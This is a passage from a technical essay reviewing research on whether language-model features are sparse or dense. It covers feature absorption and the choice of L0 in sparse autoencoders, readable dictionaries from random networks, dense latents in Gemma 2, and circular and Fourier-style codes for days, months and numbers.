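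Merging the features doesn't worsen the reconstruction because "short" never appears without its parent feature, "starts with S". If it did, the merged latent would add the parent when it was absent. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four planted features at right angles and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the autoencoder absorbed the parent. When the child occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

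Absorption makes a feature look sparser than it is. In the fully hierarchical case, the parent was active on 25% of inputs, but its latent was active on only the 20% where the child was absent. With more children, the parent's latent would have more gaps. For example, a feature for "noun" would be the parent of every feature for a particular noun. If the dictionary had a latent for each common noun, the "noun" latent might be active only on rare nouns, or might not exist. So we should expect absorption to hide dense features in particular, because they have the most children.

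Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in real language models. They used Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2, and compared its latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activation vectors. One latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", which activated a latent for variants of that word instead.

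The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was using "starts with S" on a token where the main latent was off.

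They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure depends on thresholds they chose by inspection. It counts only cases where a single other latent clearly takes over, so they think it underestimates the true rate. But they looked only at first letters, where the hierarchy is unusually strict, so we can't infer how common absorption is among other kinds of features.

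### What happens when L0 is wrong?

TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, so they avoid part of this problem. But the researcher has to choose L0 without knowing how many features are active. *Sparse but Wrong* tests what happens when the choice doesn't match the data.

The main test uses fifty planted features at right angles to each other, with densities from 5% to 34.5%. Most of the features are dense by the 0.1 cutoff. They are also correlated, and an average of eleven are active on each input. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder learned every feature correctly. So sparse autoencoders can recover dense features, at least when the features are at right angles and L0 matches the average number active.

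With L0 set to 18, the autoencoder still learned many correct latents, but others mixed several features. With L0 set to 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. Latents contained a positive amount of each feature that tended to occur with their own feature and a negative amount of each that tended not to.

The limit on L0 causes this. If eleven features are active but only five latents can be, a correct dictionary has to leave out six features. A latent that also includes some of the features that usually occur with its own recovers part of what is missing. At L0 = 5, the autoencoder with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a correct dictionary under the same limit. In a smaller test, where the true L0 was 2, the autoencoder started with the correct dictionary and an L0 of 1.8, and training still moved it away from that dictionary.

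This undermines a common way of comparing autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower error at a given L0. When L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary scores better on this test than the correct one.

The right L0 is harder to determine for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from how much the latents' directions overlap, since latents that mix features tend to overlap more. In the planted data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders near that point also did best at detecting known concepts with a handful of latents. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the paper concludes that most are too sparse.

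The warning about low values seems sound, but 200 is not a good estimate of the number of active features. On Gemma, the measure barely changed over a wide range of L0 above 200. At L0 = 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so there may be no single setting that suits every latent. The best L0 also depends on the criterion. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, although they warn against treating this as an optimum.

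*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders tended to be less interpretable at k = 128 than at k = 32. A researcher who chooses L0 by readability could therefore set it well below the true number of active features. If a model had 1,000 active features and the researcher set L0 to 50, the results on planted data suggest that the latents would be mixtures of features. With 32,768 latents, their average density would still be only 0.15%, and the researcher couldn't detect the problem from reconstruction error.

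### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In all of these failures, the network has features and the autoencoder describes them badly. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned no features. On Sam Marks's randomised Pythia-70m, most latents were dense and had no obvious pattern. When he and his colleagues randomised everything except the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), the best latents responded to small groups of related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

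Bricken and colleagues had found something similar when they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

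The later result seems to contradict this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model read examples of text where the latent was active and wrote an explanation. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. The more accurate these judgements were, the higher the explanation scored.

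In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The gap was wider for the smallest model and narrower for the largest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. The control's scores were close to chance.

These findings are compatible, partly because the tests measure different things. A latent active only on the token "man" would get a high score because it is easy to explain, but it would be weak evidence of a learned concept. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. Both earlier teams had also found some single-token latents, although most of the latents in Marks's test were dense. Latents from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers,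 which is consistent with their representing more abstract properties. The automated scores did not reflect this difference.

The size of the dictionary may explain why the gap narrowed. Heap and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many latents as the model has dimensions, and suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to explain. The largest model's autoencoders had about 262,000 latents each, or about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while Pythia-70m's had 32,768, fewer than one per token. A dictionary with room for every token could describe a random network largely by assigning latents to individual tokens.

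The choice of autoencoder probably also explains why Marks's test found dense latents. Heap and colleagues used TopK with k = 32, which fixes the average density for Pythia-70m at 0.1%. At most 320 of the 32,768 latents could then be active on more than a tenth of tokens, whatever the network contained. Marks's test came before TopK autoencoders were in common use, so it probably used a sparsity penalty, which doesn't impose such a limit. Another difference is that Marks and his colleagues studied the internal layers called MLPs, while Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

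One possible explanation for why a random network gives readable latents is that text is already sparse, since any given token is absent from most positions. A random network that receives a consistent vector for each token can pass on much of this structure. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random layers can preserve sparse structure and may increase it, though they leave open which effect matters more in transformers. If so, the autoencoder describes the activations correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat its latents as something the network had learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

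### What does a readable dictionary tell us about the network?

Readable latents are still good evidence that the activations contain patterns that track something in the text. The noise control had the same limit on L0, so its latents were just as sparse on average. But explanations of them were almost useless, and their reconstructions were often much worse.

A sparse, readable dictionary is much weaker evidence about the network's own variables. We would expect one if those variables were sparse, but we could easily get one even if they were dense, through composed latents, absorption or an L0 that was too low. The same dictionary could also come from an untrained network that passes on the identity of each token. Comparing trained and random networks can exclude only this last possibility. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the separate question of whether trained autoencoders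 beat random baselines.

Experiments on the running model, such as the Arabic-script test, are better evidence, but they don't show that a latent is a single variable. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's spelling because the latent contained a second feature. Chanin and colleagues could isolate that feature only because they already had a probe for it.

Dense latents are more informative than sparse ones about whether the true features are sparse. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that is active on half of all tokens takes up one of the k places on each of those tokens, and absorption tends to break it up. If such a latent remains after training, the sparsity constraint probably isn't why it is dense.

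## What have measurements on language models found about sparse and dense features?

In 2023, Deng and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how many features a typical activation vector contains. They used sparse coding, which predates the sparse autoencoder and has the same kind of loss, a squared error plus an L1 penalty. It finds a vector's coefficients with an iterative algorithm instead of a trained encoder. The algorithm picks the dictionary direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats this on the remainder until no direction fits well enough to justify its penalty.

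The obvious measure is the number of non-zero coefficients, but on artificial data this overestimated the number of active features. The team preferred two measures that give small coefficients little weight. The average coefficient norm is the sum of an input's coefficients divided by the largest one, with both averaged over inputs. If each input has two coefficients of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, the count is 102 but the average coefficient norm is 3. The normalized loss is

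(‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁) / (λ‖α‖∞)

where Φ is the dictionary, α is the list of coefficients and ‖α‖∞ is the largest of them. With an exact reconstruction, this equals the average coefficient norm, and any error raises it.

To calibrate the measures, the team generated 256-dimensional vectors from 1,024 planted features with random directions. Every feature was equally likely to be active, with a strength between 0 and 1. Because the average strength is a half, they counted twenty active features as ten. Both measures matched the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. A value of 20 means that forty features are active on an average input, so each is active on about 4% of inputs. The calibration therefore covered only sparse features, not a mixture of sparse and dense ones.

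The team also tested both measures on three kinds of data without sparse linear structure. The first was a Gaussian cloud, which varies equally in every direction. The second also had random directions, but its vectors varied enormously in length. In the third, each coordinate had the same size and a random sign, which is equivalent to 256 independent yes-or-no variables that are each on half the time. This third dataset is the purest form of the density hypothesis. Both measures clearly separated all three controls from the sparse data.

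Deng and colleagues then applied the measures to small language models, beginning with the token embeddings of BERT (an older Google model that fills in missing words), the TinyStories models, GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. The normalized loss was far below the value for a Gaussian, and within the range where the calibration was accurate. It rose with the width of the model, but more slowly. In GPT-2, the three largest components of the embedding for "season" seemed to stand for broadcasting, times of the year and lengths of time.

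For later layers, they ran four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. They found that every layer was sparse. Sparsity was highest in the embedding layer, fell in the middle layers, and rose again in the last layers. They suggest that the middle layers detect many high-level features and the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

### What does a better fit than the controls show?

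These results are evidence against the idea that activations have no structure or consist of many independent dense variables. They are much weaker evidence that individual features have a low density, because the measures, like L0, count the features active on each input, and a few features that are always active would also give a low value.

Dense variables can also appear sparse if they have a limited number of combinations. In the invented network that stored 1,024 topics as ten-digit binary numbers, a dictionary with one direction per topic would score about 1, although every variable has a density of 50%. The yes-or-no control could not produce this result, because its 256 independent variables have far too many combinations for any dictionary to include a direction for each.

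A further limit of the embedding results is that each token in the vocabulary has one embedding, so "the" counts only as much as the rarest token. A feature shared by a few very common tokens would look sparse in this test but be dense in running text. The team also did not include untrained networks among its controls, and Heap and colleagues later showed that randomised networks can yield readable sparse dictionaries too.

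*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines that had some parts frozen. Some of the baselines matched the fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction, and their latents scored nearly as well for interpretability in samples of 200 latents at an L0 of 160. A dictionary can therefore fit well and have interpretable latents even if training has not found the right directions.

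### Latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens

Autoencoders trained to be sparse often contain dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It was unclear whether these were a side effect of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined them in Gemma 2 2B, mainly using Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. These autoencoders use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

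Dense latents are a small part of the dictionary. In the final layer, the team found that 21 latents of one kind made up 20% of the dense ones. This implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6% of all latents. But each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten are active at once. In an autoencoder with an L0 of 60, they would make up at least a sixth of the active latents on a typical token.

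Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a variable that might be +3 on one token and −2 on the next. To detect such pairs, one analysis multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and scored each latent by its highest product with any other latent. Exact opposites score 1, because both cosine similarities are −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK autoencoders.

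A latent's density can understate the density of the variable behind it. According to the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, most dense latents have an opposite that is never active at the same time, so the two densities add up. If one is active on 35% of tokens and the other on 40%, the variable is active on 75%. Two opposite latents active on 8% of tokens each would not count as dense, although together they cover 16%.

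### Removing the dense directions

To find out whether training causes the dense latents, the team behind *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ran an experiment on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed from the activation vectors everything that lay in the subspace spanned by those latents, meaning all the directions that combinations of them can produce.
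3. They trained a new autoencoder on what was left.
4. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained another autoencoder.

The experiment used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The new autoencoders learned almost no dense latents after the dense subspace was removed, but learned them as before after the control removal. The number of dense latents settled early in training and stayed the same as training continued.

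This result is good evidence that dense latents are not purely an artifact of training. If optimisation alone made latents dense, a new autoencoder trained on the altered activations should have produced dense latents too. The cause seems to be a particular set of directions in the activations.

### What do the dense latents do?

The team identified six kinds, using an automated test for each.

| Kind | What the latents track | Test |
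|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Pushing the model along the direction changes the topic of its continuation |
| Nullspace | Parts of the vector with little direct effect on which token comes next | More than a fifth of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output least |
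| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected start with the same letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts the latent's activity well |
| Principal-component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

One pair of nullspace latents shows how a dense variable can be useful. In its last step, Gemma multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix to score every possible next token. Activity along some directions has almost no direct effect on these scores. But just before this multiplication, the model divides the vector by its length. A large component along one of these directions makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the other components, and with them the differences between the scores.

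Suppose two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a large component along an ignored direction halves the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, so the same token is still more likely, but by a smaller margin.

The combined activation of the pair closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the information along this direction made the model more certain. The effect was much smaller when the team held the division fixed, as we would expect if the model controls its confidence through that division. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on uncertainty, and the team doesn't know what they do.

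A variable for position is also useful because a model needs an estimate of how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop. Inserting extra line breaks did not affect one latent that seemed to track paragraphs, so it probably follows real paragraph boundaries instead of formatting. This evidence is mostly correlational, unlike the evidence from the experiment on confidence.

The context-binding latents are harder to interpret. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Pushing the model along one of the two directions often moved its continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. For the most responsive pairs, a language model judged the continuations by comparing them with examples. It found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples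 came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The team suggests that these directions work like registers that hold the current topic, although it can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

The study explains fewer than half of the dense latents. Even the explained ones may not match the model's own variables one for one, because dense latents are so often active together that a different set of directions in the same subspace would reconstruct the activations equally well. The workshop paper supports this concern by showing that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn much the same dense subspace but different individual latents.

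### Dense variables, or directions with high variance?

The removal test can't distinguish between two explanations, because removing the dense subspace would remove the dense latents under both. The subspace may contain variables that the model uses on most tokens, or it may contain a few directions along which activations vary a lot. An autoencoder that left out such a direction would make a large error on most tokens, so training would assign latents to it even if later layers didn't use it.

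The control is inconclusive because it matched the number of latents removed, not their variance. An on-off variable with density p and strength 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a density of 50% and 0.001 at a density of 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Removing a hundred dense latents therefore probably removed far more variance than removing a hundred sparse ones. A better control would remove sparse latents until the same amount of variance was lost.

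High variance can also arise without any dense variable. Suppose that 1,000 independent features, each with a density of 0.1%, have directions that share a small component. On about 63% of tokens, at least one of these features is active, so a latent along the shared direction could be active that often too. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and say that telling these from true dense features remains an open problem.

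They tested the simplest version of the high-variance reading, that dense latents only cover the directions of highest variance. If so, dense latents should lie mostly within the first few principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. One opposed pair did match the first component, but the other dense latents had little of their length in it, or even in the first five together. This is fairly strong evidence that high variance in a handful of directions does not explain most dense latents, though directions beyond the fifth could still have unusually high variance.

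Activations in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, also vary along many directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured the effective rank of activations in the model's middle layer. Effective rank estimates how many directions the variation fills, and it was about 90% of the number of dimensions for the residual stream, compared with about 60% for the outputs of the attention layers. A few directions could still have exceptionally high variance, because effective rank summarizes all directions in one number.

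The confidence experiment is better evidence that the model uses a dense variable, because it changes the model's behaviour in the way the proposed mechanism predicts. Together with the position latents, it makes the weak version of the density hypothesis very likely for Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't establish that all of the roughly 105 dense latents in the last layer are variables of this kind. That layer is also unusual, because the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers and the latents that promote a first letter become dense only at the very end.

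These counts give little support to the strong version, since more than 99% of latents are sparse. But the number of dense latents could be too low because of absorption and lookup codes, or too high because of opposed pairs and mixtures of sparse features.

### Could a dense remainder explain the reconstruction error?

An autoencoder can represent a few dense variables with a few dense latents. If dense activity filled hundreds of directions, an autoencoder with a small L0 would have too few active latents to represent it all, and much of it would end up in the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that this error falls as autoencoders grow, but apparently towards a floor above zero. They speculated that part of each activation vector has a denser structure, such as Gaussian noise.

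Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this unexplained part in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation vector x, using about 150,000 tokens, and tested it on another 97,000. If an autoencoder ignored a direction completely, the error along that direction would equal the activation along it, so a linear map could predict it perfectly. A linear map should be worse at predicting errors caused by the encoder choosing the wrong latents.

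The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and roughly half in the headline result. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation vector explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

Shrinkage cannot explain the predictable part. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activation vectors, but a map that only corrected for this would have produced predictions pointing in the same direction as the activation vectors. The cosine similarity between the predictions and the activation vectors was only about 0.5.

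Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

error = unlearned sparse features + dense remainder + mistakes introduced by the autoencoder

The dense remainder is whatever a few linear directions can't capture, such as noise or features that are not single directions. A linear map can often predict both this remainder and unlearned features, so we can't determine which is larger from predictability alone.

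Changing the size of the dictionary helps to separate them. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Sparse features that the smaller dictionaries had no room to learn would naturally explain the part that shrank.

When the team extrapolated the total error to very wide autoencoders, it levelled off above the unpredictable part. Under their model, the gap between the two is the dense remainder. A dense remainder could therefore account for some of the error, but the estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the largest autoencoder they studied. If the rarest features take enormous dictionaries to learn, the error could seem to level off but eventually fall further.

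The team checked the method on artificial activations. They took an autoencoder's own reconstructions, which are sparse sums by construction, and added known amounts of noise before or after passing them through the autoencoder again. The estimated dense remainder correlated at 0.98 with the noise added before this pass, and the estimated mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added after it. But the method failed on sums of 100,000 random directions, where the estimates varied with the number of missing features even without noise. It therefore works only if real features resemble the autoencoder's latents enough.

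The predictable size of the error may look like stronger evidence for sparse features. If features are at right angles and each is either off or on at a fixed strength, a linear function of the activation vector gives its squared length exactly. For strengths of 2 and 3, the dot product of the activation vector with 2f₁ + 3f₂ equals the squared length, which is 4 when only the first feature is on, 9 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are. Engels and colleagues argue that this is nearly true for rare, nearly perpendicular features.

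In the exact case, however, the result holds at any density, so features that are on half the time pass this test as easily as rare ones. A variable that swings symmetrically between positive and negative values does worse on the test, because +2 and −2 give the same squared length but opposite dot products. Sparsity matters only when the directions overlap, because features that are active together then add cross terms to the squared length.

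Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts affect the predictions. The unpredictable part was slightly harder for new autoencoders to learn. An autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences point towards mistakes by the original autoencoder, but they are small.

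O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, provide further evidence that much of the error consists of unlearned features. They trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on medical text alone, using 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These explained up to 20% more variance than autoencoders trained on general text. We would expect this if general autoencoders lacked latents for specialised features. But an autoencoder trained on one subject also has more room for a lookup code, so the better reconstruction doesn't show that the new latents match variables in the model.

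### Larger models and the penalty on dense latents

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Counting their dense latents would be a limited test of whether larger models have dense features, because training penalized latents that were active too often. If the count were low, the penalty could be the reason. Some of the autoencoders also have a target L0 of only 10, which ten always-active latents would reach on their own.

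The penalty builds on a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. A commenter objected that frequent latents might be the basic directions of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve the interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's own features. The later evidence on confidence and position strengthens this objection, at least for some dense latents.

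*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that latents can appear to track reasoning when they respond to words that are common in reasoning text. Its evidence doesn't settle whether the model spreads information about reasoning over many features. If it does, each latent would hold only a small part, and a search for single reasoning latents could miss that information.

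## Do language models hold codes that are dense within a rare context?

nostalgebraist's reply to Bushnaq predicts a particular pattern: a topic rarely comes up, but when it does, most of the variables for it are active. Days of the week make a simple example. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle and stores each day as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. With Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees and has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78). Of the fourteen coordinates for the seven days, only Monday's sine is zero. If one token in 2,000 names a day, both coordinates have a density of about 0.05% or less across all text, but the cosine is active on every token that names a day and the sine on about six in seven.

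The density counts for Gemma 2 can't show this pattern because they average over all tokens. An autoencoder could also hide it by giving each day its own latent. Researchers have therefore had to look at individual topics.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that need more than one dimension. It defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset, and calls the feature active on that subset. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. A circle is an example, because its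 two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both non-zero.

This definition doesn't cover every code that is dense within a context. If size and furriness in Bushnaq's animal-drawing network are independent across animals, they count as two one-dimensional features, so a search for irreducible features would miss them.

The search used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The sparsity penalty discourages representing a circle with a few latents, because several of them would be active on nearly every relevant input. Engels and colleagues expected an autoencoder to learn many latents with similar directions instead. So they grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

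In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group of features, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The clearest circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is more like a cone.

The day circle in GPT-2 fits the definition of an irreducible feature only approximately. Its two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation tried, so they were far from independent. But about 48% of the points lay close to a single line, whereas an ideal irreducible feature would have few points near any one line. Most other groups of latents did worse on both measures.

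To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly. The team then moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation vector with its average over all the prompts. If the model used the circle, its answer should change to match the new day.

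In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector, especially for days. The plane found through the autoencoder's latents in Mistral also worked. In layer 8, moving a point within that plane put the new answer's score an average of 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts.

This is strong evidence that later layers get the day named in the prompt from the circle, but weaker evidence about how they do the arithmetic. GPT-2 also has a day circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

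### Is the circle continuous, or just seven points?

If a model only uses seven points on the circle, seven sparse features could describe them just as well. A continuous circle would be harder to describe with a short list of latents. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral. Adding "very early" moved a day towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next.

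Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts but doubt that they represent time. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

In another test, the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving its representation of "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day on the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the plane of the circle, along a direction that separated late times from early ones, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but apparently not as positions between the days on this circle.

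Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations at angles midway between them either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation vectors stayed near the angle of one of the two days, and moved towards the centre of the circle as the prompt became more evenly balanced. When the team moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, later activity changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same experiment in a late layer gave a smoother change, so smooth steering close to the output is poor evidence that the earlier representation is continuous.

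These results favour seven discrete states, though the evidence from sensitivity is less certain than the rest because part of the step-like pattern comes from the output scores for the day names, which are discrete. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a naturally discrete concept like the day of the week may be a poor guide to continuous ones such as colour.

This makes the day circle a rather weak example of a dense code. Two coordinates that are nearly always non-zero can describe the seven states, but so can seven features that are active one at a time. The circle is more compact because it needs only two dimensions, while seven features at right angles would need seven. But only seven combinations of the two coordinates occur, so the coordinates don't vary independently.

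### How models represent numbers

Numbers are a better example. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL further to add numbers up to 260, then measured how much each part of the model raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. The scores rose and fell in waves, mainly very long waves and waves that repeated every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers.

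For 15 + 93, the long waves favoured numbers near 108. A wave with period 2 favoured even numbers, and a wave with period 10 favoured numbers ending in 8. Together, these were enough to pick out 108.

Removing the long waves from the outputs of the MLP layers reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the errors were often multiples of 10. Removing the short waves from the attention layers, which move information between tokens, reduced accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were all smaller than 6. The model therefore relied on the long waves for the approximate size of the answer and the short waves for its last digit.

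Zhou and colleagues call these representations sparse in the frequency domain, because a few frequencies stand out. But the variables for those frequencies are dense across numbers. With periods 2, 5 and 10, for example, the number 14 becomes

- 1 for period 2, where even numbers are 1 and odd numbers are −1
- 0.31 and −0.95 for period 5
- −0.81 and 0.59 for period 10.

The sines for periods 5 and 10 are zero only for multiples of five, and the other three coordinates are never zero. The code also combines two independent properties of a number, its parity and its remainder after division by 5, which together determine its last digit. A variable with two values and another with five can therefore distinguish ten cases, as in Bushnaq's argument for dense variables.

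*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) extended the finding by modeling numbers as a generalized helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for size. According to the literature review in *Close enough?* (2026), other researchers have found similar wave-like codes across model families, and separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

The most informative follow-up for this question is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). It suggests that Llama 3.1 8B adds months and days as ordinary numbers rather than by moving around each concept's own circle. For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February.

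They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, perhaps because month sums never have a hundreds digit. The model sometimes had the right sum even when it answered a month question incorrectly, since copying the state from those questions into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total 63% of the time.

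The addition itself used waves with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, for months, days and hours alike. It depended heavily on just 28 MLP neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other MLP neurons in that layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

This changes how we should read the earlier experiments on circles. Engels and colleagues had good evidence that changing the day on the circle changes the answer. But in Llama 3.1 8B, at least, the circle seems to supply the day, and a general addition mechanism seems to compute the answer from it. Feucht and colleagues studied only that model in detail, so Mistral 7B might work differently.

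The model reuses the same variables for months, days, hours and plain numbers, which suggests treating all of this addition as one task. The density of these variables depends on how often the model adds anything, so it must be higher than the density of any one kind of question. If each kind of calendar question had its own variables, they would be very rare.

### Does the arrangement of features carry information?

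The circles also suggest that a list of features may leave out important information about how their directions are arranged. In 2024, Jake Mendel, Bushnaq's co-author on *Circuits in Superposition*, imagined a perfect autoencoder whose latents all had accurate descriptions. Someone who knew only what each latent meant, when it was active, and that the directions were nearly at right angles could build a new activation space with the same features. But in that space, Monday might be no closer to Tuesday than to Arabic script, and later layers that relied on the original arrangement would no longer work.

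Superposition explains why directions overlap, but not why the days of the week are in order around their circle. The simplest version of superposition implies that it shouldn't matter which features overlap, and Mendel argued that the actual pattern is too orderly for that. Besides the circles, he pointed to maps of latents, where related ones lie close together, and to larger dictionaries, where one latent often splits into several with related meanings.

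We could fill the gap by including the whole decoder matrix in the explanation. Mendel objects that nobody understands that matrix, so it would explain no more than the model's own weights. A commenter noted that the similarities between all pairs of features would determine their arrangement, apart from an overall rotation. That is correct, but a dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs.

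Mendel's argument shows that a list of sparse features can be accurate but incomplete, though the model may not use all of the order we can see. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, doesn't seem to use the day circle to add days. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in training data can produce circular arrangements, so some of the order may just reflect how people write about days.

An ordered arrangement also doesn't imply a dense code, since seven sparse features, one for each day, could have directions arranged in a circle. We need to know whether later layers read the seven days separately or read the coordinates of the plane, and we can't learn that from the arrangement alone.

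### How autoencoders cover a curve

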